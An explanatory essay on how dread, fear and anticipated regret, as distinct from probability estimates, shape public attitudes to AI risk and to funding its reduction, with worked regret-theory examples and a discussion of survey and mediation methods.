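# How Anticipated Emotions Such as Dread and Regret Shape Attitudes to AI Risk and Its Funding

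## Feelings about the future and estimates of risk

Risk perception is the branch of psychology that studies how people judge dangers, and why they take precautions against some and ignore others. Researchers have repeatedly found that how frightened people are of a danger doesn't always match how likely they think it is. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a natural place to look for this gap. Suppose one woman puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 1% and is very afraid, while a man puts it at 20% and is calm. Which of them will support regulation of AI companies, and which will give money to people trying to make AI safer?

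If people act on their estimates, the calm man will do more than the frightened woman, other things being equal, because he thinks the danger is twenty times as likely as she does. If they act on their feelings, she will do more. Someone who acts on an estimate should respond to a better forecast, but someone who acts on fear may carry on as before when the forecast falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the calm man may do nothing when it rises to 30%. Similarly, a poll that finds most voters worry about AI does not measure how likely they think the danger is. Support that rests on fear may also not last. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) describes public panics in which concern about a problem surges and then collapses, usually without any sudden change in the risk itself.

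People use "AI risk" loosely, for harms ranging from job losses, fraud and accidents with systems that act on their own to existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. These risks differ in familiarity as well as size. Most people can picture losing a job and may know somebody who has, but nobody has seen human extinction. Funding here means money for reducing these risks. It includes both private gifts, from small donations to large foundations' grants, and government spending on safety research, testing and oversight.

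### Feelings now and feelings forecast

Standard theories of choice give feelings a small role. They assume that a person judges how bad and how likely each possible outcome is, then combines the two judgments into a decision. Loewenstein and colleagues call this the consequentialist view, and their review aims to show what it leaves out. They first distinguish anticipated emotions, which people expect to feel later, from anticipatory emotions, which people feel now when they think about a risk.

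An anticipatory emotion is a feeling that a person has now, at the thought of something that may happen later. An anticipated emotion is a forecast of how the person would feel later if it did happen. Forecasts fit easily into the consequentialist view, because expected regret is one more bad consequence to weigh by its likelihood. *Anticipated Emotions as Guides to Choice* describes people making such forecasts by simulating what life would be like with one outcome or another. Anticipatory emotions fit badly. They arise at the moment of decision, and they can push behaviour in a direction that the person's own weighing does not favour. (The vocabulary varies: Schlösser, Dunning and Fetchenhauer (2013), in *What a Feeling*, write of "immediate" emotions where Loewenstein and colleagues write "anticipatory".)

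Hope, fear and felt dread (the unpleasant feeling of awaiting something bad) are normally anticipatory. Regret and guilt about a future disaster are normally anticipated, since the person has yet to learn how things turn out, as in "if I did nothing and it happened, I would never forgive myself." But the same emotion can be of either kind. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, points out that some people who are not frightened at the time still refuse to fly, because they expect to be frightened on the plane and want to avoid it. Their fear is anticipated. Guilt can also be felt in the present, as when someone feels bad today about having given nothing so far.

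Extinction would leave nobody to feel regret, so a donor who gives to avoid regret must have in mind a lesser disaster or the last months before extinction.

Loewenstein and colleagues propose that people respond to a risk with both thoughts and feelings, which affect each other but have partly different causes. When the two conflict, feelings often determine what people do. They call this the risk-as-feelings hypothesis. In a study they ran for the article, they asked 115 college students to imagine finding out that their taxi driver was drunk, with no other taxi around and five miles to walk. On scales from 0 to 5, students rated themselves as more worried than the average student would be (3.71 against 3.16) and as more likely to get out (2.93 against 2.39). Students who put their own worry further above the average student's also tended to put their own likelihood of getting out further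 above the average student's, with a correlation of 0.58. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove much, because a student who simply thinks drunk drivers are more dangerous than others do would give the same answers.

An experiment by Ned Welch, one of the four researchers, comes closer to showing causation. He offered students a dollar to tell a joke in front of their class the following week. Half of them first watched two minutes of the horror film *The Shining*. A third of the students who had not seen the clip agreed to tell a joke, compared with 6% of those who had. The film contained no information about joke-telling, so fear itself seems to have made students less willing, although the groups had only about thirty students each. When the day came and students could change their minds, the shares fell to 13% of those who had not seen the clip and none of those who had.

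That last drop shows one way that feelings about a risk can diverge from estimates of it. Fear tends to rise as a threat gets closer in time, even if the person's view of its likelihood and severity doesn't change. Vividness has a similar effect. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study in which people would pay more for flight insurance against death from terrorist acts than against death from all possible causes, which include terrorism. Probability affects feelings less than one might expect. In an investment study by Weber and Hsee, the prices people would pay tracked the odds of gains and losses, but their reported worry barely did.

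### Three meanings of dread

Researchers use the word "dread" for three different things. One is felt dread, the ordinary meaning, which is presumably part of what the frightened woman feels.

The dread factor is a statistical measure. Psychologists ask people to rate hazards on several scales, then look for scales whose ratings rise and fall together. Slovic (1987), in *Perception of risk*, gave a widely taught version. According to course notes for Sacramento State's *Honors 101*, the dread group includes whether a hazard is catastrophic, fatal, involuntary, unfairly distributed, hard to reduce and dangerous to future generations. Nuclear power is the standard example of a high scorer. One scale measures dread itself, but most describe the hazard, and a person can answer those without feeling anything. A frightened woman and a calm man would presumably both rate extinction by AI as catastrophic,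 fatal and bad for future generations. Loewenstein and colleagues take the factor as a clear sign of emotional evaluation, but that seems too quick. How closely it follows feeling is a disputed empirical question.

In economic models, dread makes waiting for bad news unpleasant, so people will give something up to shorten the wait. Chris Dawson and Sam Johnson studied dread using survey data collected from nearly 14,000 people in the UK between 1991 and 2024. According to the University of Bath, where Dawson works, they found that dreading a future financial loss had more than six times the emotional impact of looking forward to an equal gain. Actual losses had about twice the impact of equal gains. People with a larger imbalance between dread and positive anticipation avoided risk more and were less willing to wait for delayed rewards. Dread can also lead people to protect themselves less.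 Dawson gives the example of medical screening, which some people would rather skip than endure a long wait for results. It is unclear whether any of this carries over from household finances to AI, because people can't choose to find out sooner whether an AI catastrophe will happen.

Writers often switch between these meanings. *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, a Nieman Reports guide for journalists, explains "the dread factor" as the rule that the worse an outcome is, the more we fear it, which conflates severity with fear. If a survey finds that dread predicts support for AI regulation, the interpretation depends on how the questions were worded. Respondents may have reported how they felt, or only how many people they thought the technology could kill.

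### Affect, the affect heuristic and probability neglect

Affect is fainter and more general than fear or regret. In *The affect heuristic*, Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007) define it as a feeling of goodness or badness, conscious or not, that marks a thing as positive or negative. Their example is the word "treasure", which gives most readers a small pleasant feeling before they think of any particular treasure.

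The affect heuristic is the habit of using that feeling as a shortcut. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed it in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* to explain why people judge riskier things to be less beneficial. In reality, risk and benefit tend to go together, if anything, because societies rarely tolerate a dangerous activity that benefits nobody. But someone who likes mobile phones will tend to rate them useful and safe, and someone who dislikes them will tend to rate them less useful and more dangerous. On this account, both ratings come from one overall feeling.

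A less emotional explanation is that people work out a net balance of good and bad and report it on both scales. To test this, Finucane and colleagues had 54 psychology students in Australia rate the risks and benefits of 23 items such as cars, pesticides and alcohol, and gave about half the students only 5.2 seconds per rating. Time pressure should leave less room for calculation and more for feeling. For each item, they correlated the students' risk ratings with their benefit ratings. The negative correlation was stronger under time pressure, averaging −0.37 compared with −0.12 without it. A second analysis, which correlated the ratings within each student, gave a smaller difference (−0.45 against −0.33) that only approached statistical significance. In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic (2021) repeated a companion experiment, in which information about a technology's risks changed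 how people judged its benefits, and vice versa, and again found a strong negative relationship across three technologies.

The affect heuristic changes people's risk estimates, but under probability neglect an estimate can stay the same and stop affecting how people respond. Sunstein, a legal scholar, uses the term for cases where strong emotion makes people focus on how bad an outcome would be rather than how likely it is. In his example, a plane crash looks like terrorism, and in the following weeks people take the train or stay at home, though some of them admit that the risk of flying is tiny. The woman who says 1% and is very afraid may be like these travellers. The affect heuristic seems to fit her less well, because it should have raised her estimate.

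The clearest evidence Sunstein cites is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a possible $20 loss or a possible electric shock, painful but not dangerous. As the chance rose from 1% to 99%, the median answer rose from $1 to $18 for the loss, but only from $7 to $10 for the shock. Sunstein's own experiment is less clear. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. A tenfold increase in the risk raised the average answer by 173% when he described the cancer blandly and by 81% when he described it gruesomely. The smaller increase for the gruesome description fits the prediction, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both increases were also far below the tenfold rise that standard theory predicts, so people seem to be fairly insensitive to small probabilities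 even when the risk is described blandly.

### Influence and distortion

None of the evidence so far shows that the frightened woman has made a mistake, and some research suggests that people decide badly when they feel too little.

The best-known case is a card game devised by the neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues. Players drew from four decks. Two paid $100 a card but had occasional losses so large that anyone who stuck with them would end up poorer. The other two paid $50 a card and were safer. After some experience, healthy players showed a small change in skin conductance, a sign of arousal, just before they drew from a risky deck. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex showed no such reaction. They went back to the risky decks sooner after a loss and often went bankrupt, although they understood the game and wanted to win. Damasio interprets the bodily reaction as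 a summary of what a person has learned about the likely consequences of a choice.

Loewenstein and colleagues point out, however, that the patients lost because of how the experimenters had filled the decks. If the risky decks had paid better on average, fear would have held the healthy players back and the patients would have come out ahead. Something similar may happen with pensions, where fear of losses has kept many employees in bonds while shares returned far more over the long run.

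A feeling influences someone when it changes what they conclude or do, and it causes a distortion when that change moves them away from what the evidence and their own aims support. To show distortion, a researcher needs a standard that doesn't depend on the feeling. The card game has one because the experimenter knows what each deck pays, and the joke experiment has one because the fear came from an unrelated film. There is no comparable standard for human extinction by AI, since it has never happened and so there are no past frequencies to consult.

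Sunstein regards probability neglect as mostly irrational, but he says people might do well to focus on the worst case when they cannot assign probabilities at all. Whether this exception applies to AI extinction depends on whether figures like 1% and 20% are real estimates or just numbers that people produce when asked, and that is disputed.

If the 1% is a real estimate, it is hard to call her fear excessive, because one per cent of eight billion people is eighty million. The man who is calm at 20% may have the reaction that needs explaining. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that people feel little fear of dangers that evolution did not prepare them for, such as cars, guns and hamburgers, even when they recognise the threat. They extend the idea to global warming, where precautions may require a level of public fear that does not exist. That was a conjecture about climate in 2001, and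 applying it to AI is a further stretch, but it suggests that a lack of feeling can also mislead people.

Scholars also disagree about what counts as an error. Sunstein discusses the view, which he associates with Slovic, that ordinary people have a "rival rationality" because they care whether a risk is voluntary, controllable and fairly shared, and not only how many deaths to expect. On this view, someone who fears AI more than the expected deaths would warrant may be objecting to a few companies imposing a danger on everyone else. Sunstein sees some truth in this, but he thinks that when the public worries far more than experts do, as with nuclear power or shark attacks, probability neglect is a large part of the reason.

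Even mistaken fear harms the people who feel it. *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003) treats public fear as a harm in itself and argues that governments should reduce it, whether or not it is justified, when the benefits of doing so outweigh the costs. Loewenstein and colleagues likewise favour policies that reduce both real risks and irrational fears, though in 2001 they found very little research on how to calm a whole society.

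## What theories of dread and regret predict

If fear is a harm in itself, then waiting for a disaster harms the people who fear it, even if it never comes. Many people who need a filling ask for the first available appointment, and Loewenstein (1987), in *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption*, explained choices like this by treating dread as a separate harm. Standard economic models of choice over time leave that harm out. They predict that people will put off a bad event whenever they can, because people discount the future and a later event should bother them less.

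### Dread as a cost of waiting

In the simplest version of the model, the total badness of an event is the harm it does plus the unpleasantness of every period spent expecting it. If a dental procedure is 10 units bad and each week of waiting adds 1, having it today totals 10 units and having it in eight weeks totals 18. Discounting favors waiting, but it would have to shrink the later total by more than 40% to make waiting the better choice.

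Loewenstein asked 30 undergraduates for the most they would pay now to avoid various events, each certain to happen either immediately or after a delay of up to ten years. They would pay less to avoid losing $1,000 if the loss was further off, as the standard model predicts. But they would pay slightly more to avoid a non-lethal electric shock in three days than one right away, and a lot more to avoid one in a year or in ten years. In a second survey, he asked 37 people for the lowest upfront payment they would accept to clean 100 hamster cages. They wanted $30 on average to do it within the week and $37 to do it in a year. Only two asked for less for the later date. The samples were small and the choices hypothetical, but Loewenstein cites older experiments with real shocks that gave similar results.

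The full model has a parameter for how vividly people can picture the event (α), one for how quickly dread fades as the event gets more distant (δ), an ordinary discount rate (r) and the length of time the event lasts (L). People want to bring a bad event forward when

(α/δ)(1 − e^(−δL)) > 1 − e^(−rL)

The left side is the dread that a slightly longer wait would add, and the right side is the benefit of delaying the harm slightly. For a very brief event, the condition becomes α > r. For a permanent one it becomes α > δ, which is harder to meet because Loewenstein assumes δ > r. So people should want to get brief, vivid events over with and put off lasting ones, such as the loss of a leg. Extinction is permanent, so the model gives little reason to expect frightened people to want it sooner.

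### Paying to remove a threat, or not thinking about it

Loewenstein's model covers only events that are certain to happen. Caplin and Leahy's *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (2001) extends expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty, to include anticipatory emotions. It shows that these feelings can make people inconsistent over time. For instance, a donor might plan to give next year and change her mind once the feeling behind the plan has faded.

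When a loss is uncertain, dread could either raise or lower what a person will pay to prevent it. If a loss of 40 has a 2% chance of happening, the expected harm is 0.8, and someone who felt no dread would pay up to 0.8 to remove the threat. If waiting adds 0.6 in dread, she should pay up to 1.4. But she can also get rid of the dread by not thinking about the threat, which may take no effort, and her limit then falls back to 0.8. In practice she may pay nothing, because a threat she never thinks about won't come up when she decides how to use her money.

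Loewenstein's account of saving for retirement includes both responses. Young people tend to avoid thinking about old age because it is unpleasant, so they feel little dread and save little. As retirement gets closer, the prospect of running short of money becomes hard to ignore, and they save more, partly to relieve their anxiety. NYU's *Anticipatory Utility* page summarises a similar model of AIDS policy, in which fear keeps people from getting tested, so a good policy has to work around that fear.

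Whether people pay to reduce a risk or avoid thinking about it should depend partly on whether paying ends the dread. Dawson and Johnson (2026), in *Asymmetric Anticipatory Emotions and Economic Preferences*, argue that people dread even a small chance of something bad, which would help explain why they pay much more to cut a risk from 1% to zero than from 2% to 1%. But no AI safety programme can credibly promise to bring the risk to zero. If a programme halves the 2% chance in the example but leaves the dread unchanged, it is worth only 0.4 to her, because the dread, worth 0.6, remains. Not thinking about AI would make her feel better than paying would. However, the simple model leaves out the possibility that giving would make her feel less helpless even if the risk hardly changed.

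The model also gives campaigners a reason for caution. Loewenstein describes school districts that strapped student drivers into a wheeled chair, sent it down a ramp and stopped it abruptly at five miles per hour. The students presumably already knew that crashes were violent, and the device was meant to make them feel it. In the model, this raises α and therefore dread. More dread could lead people to drive carefully or give to AI safety, but it also makes avoidance more attractive to anyone who can manage it.

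### A survey estimate of dread and savouring

Dawson and Johnson, whose main results on British households appeared earlier, estimated dread without asking anyone about it. Every year, interviewers for the British Household Panel Survey asked people whether they expected to be financially better off, worse off or about the same a year later. Respondents also completed a 12-item questionnaire on psychological distress, scored from 0 to 36, with questions such as whether they had lost sleep over worry. For each person, the researchers compared well-being in years when they expected to be worse off with well-being in years when they expected no change, and treated the difference as dread. They used the same method with expected gains to estimate savouring, the pleasure of looking forward to something good.

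Expecting to be worse off was associated with a fall of 0.58 points in well-being, and expecting to be better off with a rise of 0.09, which gives the sixfold ratio. Having already become worse off was associated with a fall of 1.06, and having become better off with a rise of 0.52, a ratio of about two. If losses hurt twice as much as gains please, anticipating a loss should also weigh about twice as much as anticipating a gain. Dawson and Johnson attribute the remaining factor of about three to "dread aversion", meaning that dread is a stronger emotion than savouring even when the stakes feel equal.

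The sixfold ratio is imprecise because the savouring estimate it divides by is very small. The 95% confidence interval for savouring runs from 0.03 to 0.16, so with the dread estimate held fixed, the ratio could be anywhere from under 4 to over 20. The survey also did not measure how much better or worse off people expected to be. If the typical expected loss was a redundancy and the typical expected gain a small pay rise, dread would look stronger than it is. Dawson and Johnson try to address this by controlling for people's circumstances in the following year. Low mood might also make people pessimistic about money, and the researchers accept that their results are correlational. *The asymmetric effect of expectations on subjective well-being* (2015) also reports a strong asymmetry, but it uses twelve waves of the same survey, so it is not independent confirmation.

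Dawson and Johnson use dread to explain why cautious people also tend to be impatient. Someone who takes a gamble with a delayed result dreads losing while she waits, and gets only weak pleasure from savouring a possible win. She would rather not gamble, and if she has to, she wants the result soon. Their example is a coin toss to win or lose $100, settled after three periods. If losses count double, dread is twice as strong as savouring, and each period of anticipation is worth 5% of the outcome, she would be just as happy with an immediate toss in which she could lose $100 but win only $55.

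AI development looks a bit like a delayed gamble with large possible gains and losses, so people prone to dread might be keener to slow it down or stop it. The survey evidence that dread makes people avoid risk is weak even before it is applied to AI. Nearly 7,000 respondents rated their willingness to take risks from 1 to 10. The model predicts a score of 5.11 for people whose dread relative to savouring is two standard deviations above average, and 5.63 for people two standard deviations below. The link is no longer statistically significant once the researchers control for both loss aversion and the "Big Five" personality traits. The University of Bath announced that the effects of dread remained significant after accounting for personality, which is true for patience but not for risk in these fuller models. Most of the drop comes from controlling for neuroticism, a tendency towards frequent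 negative emotion. That control may be too strict, since a tendency to dread things is arguably part of being neurotic.

The evidence for a link with patience is stronger, though the link is also small. On a 100-point scale, the predicted scores are 64 for people at the high end of the dread imbalance and 68 for people at the low end. But the scale covers things like sticking to a diet and being trusted with money, so it measures general self-control and provides little evidence about whether people want bad news sooner.

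### Regret theory and a worked example

People feel dread before they know an outcome and regret when they look back on it. Bell (1982), in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, proposed that people sometimes break the rules of expected utility theory because they care about more than money. A person may regret her choice if she learns that another option would have been better, and she may be willing to give up some money to avoid that regret. Loomes and Sugden (1982) published a similar idea in *Regret theory*.

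In their theory, a person choosing between two options subtracts what the second would give her from what the first would give her in each possible state of the world. She applies a function Q to each difference, weights the result by the probability of that state, and adds up the weighted results. If the sum is positive, she prefers the first option. If Q(x) is x, this is ordinary expected value. Regret affects the choice when Q grows faster than the difference, so that missing out by 40 feels more than forty times as bad as missing out by 1. Q is symmetric, with Q(−x) = −Q(x), because she would be glad after one choice of whatever she would regret after the other.

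Here is an invented example. A safety programme costs 1 and prevents a loss of 40 that has a 2% chance of happening.

| | Disaster on the way (2%) | No disaster on the way (98%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fund the programme | −1 | −1 |
| Don't fund it | −40 | 0 |
| Difference | +39 | −1 |

The programme has a 2% chance of a net gain of 39 and a 98% chance of a net loss of 1. Its expected value is 0.02 × 39 − 0.98 × 1 = −0.20, so a funder who considers only expected value rejects it. Suppose she also anticipates regret and relief, and values each outcome x at Q(x) = x + 0.02x|x|, where the second term represents those emotions. Then Q(39) = 69.42 and Q(−1) = −1.02. The programme's value to her is now 0.02 × 69.42 − 0.98 × 1.02 = +0.39, so she funds it.

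The 0.02 in Q is arbitrary, but any value above about 0.007 leads to the same choice. Probability still matters in this theory, unlike in probability neglect. Regret lowers the chance of disaster at which the programme becomes worth funding from 2.5% to about 1.45%. At these payoffs, the frightened woman who puts that chance at 1% would still turn the programme down unless dread changed her decision, and the calm man who puts it at 20% would fund it on expected value alone.

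If the disaster is human extinction, the calculation changes, because nobody would be left to feel regret. There is no relief either: if she funds the programme and it works, nothing happens, and she never learns that she averted a disaster. The emotional term in the first column has to go, which turns 69.42 back into 39. The sum is now 0.02 × 39 − 0.98 × 1.02 = −0.22, and she rejects the programme. (Strictly, she can't tell that her money was wasted either, since a quiet future looks the same whether or not the programme was needed. Dropping that small term as well takes her back to −0.20.)

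So for anyone who thinks it through, regret gives almost no reason to pay to prevent extinction. With a lesser disaster, regret tips the decision in the example towards funding if she has at least a 36% chance of finding out what her choice had done. An AI accident that killed thousands and led to a public inquiry would meet that condition, so people acting on anticipated regret should care more about such disasters than their size alone justifies.

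### Regrets that pull the other way

A person could also regret slowing down AI, since that might delay something valuable, such as a new medicine. Suppose that, besides the 2% chance of disaster, there is a separate 2% chance that the programme delays a cure worth 40. If the cure is delayed, funding leaves her 41 worse off than not funding. The expected value of funding falls to −1.00. Regret, which previously added 0.59 to the case for the programme, now subtracts 0.08, bringing the total to −1.08. People would be alive to regret a late cure, so that regret still counts if the disaster is extinction and its own emotional term drops out. The total then falls to −1.69.

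The answer therefore depends heavily on which regrets a person thinks of. In *Can anticipated regret promote rationality?* (2025), researchers in China had 133 students play a computer game in which each pump of a balloon earned points, but they lost all their points if it burst. Half of the students first recalled a decision they regretted and imagined how they would feel if they took a risk and lost everything. They stopped after 6.05 pumps on average, compared with 7.29 in the other group, a medium-sized effect. But the researchers didn't ask them to imagine stopping early and then finding out how much further they could have gone. Recalling a painful mistake may also have worsened their mood, so the effect might not come from anticipated regret alone.

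In *Regulatory Mode and Risk-Taking*, Panno, Lauriola and Pierro (2015) used a similar game with 110 students and asked them how much they would regret missing out on the prize. Before playing, one group wrote about times they had compared or criticised themselves and others, and the other wrote about times they had got straight on with things. The first group expected more regret (4.73 against 4.06 on a 7-point scale) and pumped the balloon less (27.6 against 34.2). Bursting the balloon is also a way to miss the prize, which may explain why people who expected more regret played more safely. The paper also cites studies of lotteries and negotiation in which anticipated regret led people to take more risk. Appeals about AI can determine which regret people consider, as when a charity asks them to imagine having done nothing or an AI company asks them to imagine a cure arriving too late.

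People rarely do calculations like the ones above, so regret theory should be judged by how well it predicts their choices. The evidence is mixed. In an experiment reported in *Regret theory and risk attitudes*, Somasundaram and Diecidue (2017) found that most people were averse to regret, but their attitudes to risk didn't match the theory's predictions. Whether people would get feedback on their choices affected both their regret aversion and their risk attitudes, which fits the idea that regret depends on learning the outcome. *Similarity Judgments in Choice under Uncertainty* (1998) offers another explanation for the choices that regret theory predicts, based on how similar the options look, so those choices alone don't show that regret caused them.

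Because Q compares options two at a time, a person can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Loomes and Sugden, in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, argue that under a broader version of the theory she would not cycle through these options forever, and nobody could bankrupt her by selling her a series of swaps. Even so, a safety programme might look good to her compared with doing nothing and bad compared with some third use of the money.

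### Minimax regret

Decision theorists also use "regret" to mean the gap between what an option gives and what the best option would have given in the same state, whether or not anyone feels it. Under the minimax regret rule, a person finds the largest such gap for each option and chooses the option whose largest gap is smallest. In the original example, her largest possible regret is 1 if she funds the programme and 39 if she doesn't, so by this rule she should fund it.

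The rule does not use probabilities, so it gives the same answer whether the chance of disaster is 2% or one in a billion, whereas regret theory would reject the programme at any chance below 1.45%. This might appeal to someone who distrusts every estimate of the chance of extinction. Extinction does not change the answer either, because the gap of 39 is the same whether or not anyone survives to feel regret.

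But the answer depends on which possibilities she lists. If she adds the delayed cure, the most she can regret if she funds the programme rises to 41, which is more than 39. Under the rule, she should now decide not to fund it, however unlikely the cure is. Two people who agree on every probability could reach opposite conclusions because only one of them thought of the cure. This is a serious weakness when the rule is applied to AI, where it is easy to imagine both enormous benefits and enormous harms.

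### Errors in forecasting feelings

People who make choices to avoid future regret or dread rely on predictions of their own feelings, which psychologists call affective forecasts. These forecasts are often wrong. Gilbert and colleagues found in 2004 that people often expect more regret than they later feel. Dawson and Johnson cite a similar finding that people expect losing money to hurt far more than gaining it will please them, but the two feelings are closer in strength when the losses and gains happen. Dawson and Johnson suggest that the forecasts may include the dread people expect to feel while they wait. If so, the errors should be larger for vivid outcomes and long delays, and a possible AI catastrophe could well involve both.

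People can only decide using a forecast of how they will feel, so a mistaken forecast still affects the choice. In the worked example with survivors, she would have to overestimate her regret about threefold before funding the programme became a mistake by the theory's standard. With extinction, the whole forecast could be wrong, because she would not be alive to feel regret. If she were asked how she would feel if she did nothing and AI killed everyone, she might still imagine looking back with horror, and fund the programme as if the answer were +0.39. A survey could test for this by asking about anticipated regret separately for disasters with and without survivors.

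Extinction doesn't remove dread in the same way, because people feel dread while they are still alive. Dawson and Johnson say people may overestimate how bad dread will be, but they cite brain research suggesting that waiting for something painful really is unpleasant. Someone who donates to reduce her dread of extinction can get some relief if the gift makes her feel safer.

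## How to separate the effect of feeling from the effect of estimated risk

The frightened woman who puts the risk at 1% and the calm man who puts it at 20% could both tell a pollster that they are "very concerned" about AI, she because she is afraid and he because he thinks the danger is large. To find out whether feelings or estimates drive support for regulation, a researcher has to measure the two separately. The researcher then has the much harder task of showing that one affects support when the other stays the same.

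### Wording the questions

Each question should cover one thing, and all should refer to the same event. These invented questions concern a major disaster caused by an AI system within the next twenty years.

| What it measures | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Present fear | When you think about this disaster now, how afraid do you feel? (0–10) |
| Felt dread | How unpleasant is it, these days, to live with the possibility? (0–10) |
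| Anticipated regret | Suppose it happens and you had done nothing to help prevent it. How much would you regret that? (0–10) |
| Probability | What is the chance that it happens? (0–100%) |
| Severity | If it happened, how many people would it probably kill? |

The fear and dread questions overlap, but someone who never thinks about AI could score low on dread and still score high on fear, because the fear question has just made her think about it. People answer the regret question by supposing that the disaster happens, so even someone who thinks it almost impossible can give a high score. A careful survey would also include a question about the opposite regret, of having backed limits that turned out to delay a cure.

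The question "How concerned are you about AI?" mixes all of these. People can also take it to mean "Should somebody do something about it?", which is close to asking whether they support regulation, so concern will predict support almost by definition. "Worry" is a little closer to feeling, but people also say "I worry that it will rain" when they only mean that rain is likely.

A scale built from the dread factor would be a poor substitute for the question about felt dread. In *Judging dread*, Griffiths (2015) gave 1,838 people in 28 countries either neutrally or emotionally worded versions of the standard dread items. The emotional wording affected ratings of personal control and voluntary choice but barely changed ratings of how severe the consequences would be, which dominated the factor. A researcher who used this scale to measure emotion would therefore mostly be measuring severity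 a second time.

A question about one emotion may not separate it well from others. In *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014) asked people how upset they would be by various drug side effects. They note that in earlier work, the German word they used for "upset" correlated highly with fear, anger, sadness and disdain. Answers to a question about fear of AI may therefore largely reflect general bad feeling about AI.

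### Added explanatory power

Once feeling and estimated risk have been measured separately, the simplest analysis is a regression, which finds the weighted combination of answers that best predicts some outcome. Suppose 1,000 people answer the questions above and rate their support for a law requiring safety tests. Probability and severity together explain 20% of the variation in support, and adding fear raises the figure to 35%. Fear therefore accounts for almost a fifth of the variation that the estimates left unexplained, and with 1,000 people this is very unlikely to be chance. This result alone does not show that fear increases support over and above estimated risk.

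But the same figures can arise when fear has no effect at all. Suppose people's real beliefs about the risk explain half of the variation in support. Their stated estimates are noisy and capture only 40% of the variation in those beliefs. Their answers about fear happen to capture 62.5%, because people who believe the risk is large tend to be afraid. If the errors in the two kinds of answer are unrelated, the shares of support explained are

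estimates alone: 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20

estimates and fear: 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.625 − 2 × 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.35

where 0.25 is 0.4 × 0.625. Fear improves the prediction only because it is a second, better measure of what people believe.

Stated estimates of small risks are probably this noisy. Sunstein suggests that 4 in 100,000 and 7 in 100,000 both seem "small" to most people. He cites a study in which people would pay about the same for insurance against risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in ten million. Someone who types 1% into a survey about AI may only mean "unlikely".

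The order in which the researcher adds the measures also affects the result. In this example, if fear were entered first, it would explain 31.25% of the variation, and the estimates would add only 3.75 percentage points. Entering the estimates first, which looks cautious, credits them with everything they share with fear. But if the affect heuristic is right, some of that shared part comes from feelings that pushed the estimates up.

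A regression can also mislead if support for the law causes people to report fear. Someone who wants the law because she dislikes technology companies, for example, may say she is afraid because it fits her position. Another problem is that in the standard theory people multiply probability by severity. A regression that only adds them together will fit badly, and its estimate of fear's effect may include some of the effect of estimated risk.

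### Mediation

An experiment can rule out some of these explanations. Suppose a researcher randomly gives half of her participants an article about an AI disaster and the other half an article about something unrelated. Mediation analysis then divides the article's effect on support into a part that runs through fear and a remainder. It uses three numbers, here all in standard deviations:

- a is the article's effect on fear, say 0.5.
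- b is the difference in support that goes with one more unit of fear, among people who read the same article, say 0.4.
- The direct effect is whatever the article does to support at a given level of fear, say 0.1.

The indirect effect is a × b = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Adding the direct effect of 0.1 gives a total of 0.3, so fear appears to account for two thirds of the article's effect.

Random assignment keeps confounding out of the estimates of a and the total effect, because the two groups differed only by chance before they read anything. The estimate of b can still be confounded, since nobody assigned people their level of fear, and those who were more afraid after reading the same article may already have differed in other ways.

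Distrust of technology companies could be one such difference. Suppose that, among people who read the same article, distrust correlates 0.8 with fear and 0.5 with support, and that fear has no effect on support. More fearful people will still show more support, and the analysis will give b = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The article's total effect is still 0.3 and is now entirely direct, but the analysis will subtract 0.2 as "indirect" and report a direct effect of 0.1, so all the figures will match those in the first scenario.

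A sensitivity analysis estimates how strong an unmeasured cause like this would have to be to explain away the whole indirect effect. It usually reports a threshold, ρ*, which is the correlation the cause would have to create between the unexplained parts of fear and support. In this example ρ* is 0.4. A higher threshold is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether such a cause exists.

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of analysis for closeness, or how close a risk feels to one's own life, rather than for fear or regret. In two experiments, one on cuts to science funding and one on cyberattacks on satellites, participants wrote stories with an AI system about how a policy failure would affect them personally. Much of the effect on policy attitudes seemed to operate through closeness. The thresholds were about 0.40 for science funding, and 0.56 and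 0.62 for satellites, depending on the comparison group. An unmeasured cause that correlated equally with closeness and attitudes would need a correlation of about 0.63 with each to reach the lowest threshold, and 0.79 to reach the highest. The researchers say their estimates do not establish causal mediation, because they did not randomise closeness.

One of their results shows why the caution is needed. Writing about science funding, rather than an unrelated topic, had an indirect effect of 0.33 standard deviations on support through closeness to the issue, but the total effect was only 0.10 and not statistically significant. People who already cared about science funding may have both felt closer to the issue and supported it more, which would inflate b. That is a simpler explanation than closeness raising support by 0.33 while something else about the exercise lowered it by roughly 0.23.

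A treatment can change both fear and estimated risk. An article about an AI disaster will probably raise both, and higher risk estimates could increase support on their own. The researcher can include fear and estimated risk in the model, but then she must decide which comes first. A higher estimate could make someone afraid, or fear could raise their estimate, and answers collected in one sitting usually can't show which happened.

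### Varying probability and emotion separately

A crossed design varies probability and emotion independently, so that every combination occurs. The best-known example is the shock experiment described earlier, by Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. Its median prices were:

| | 1% chance | 99% chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 | 18 |
| A painful electric shock | $7 | $10 | 1.4 |

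People paid seven times as much to avoid the shock as to avoid the loss when each was unlikely, but little more than half as much when each was almost certain. If they simply disliked the shock more than the loss, they would have paid more to avoid it at both probabilities.

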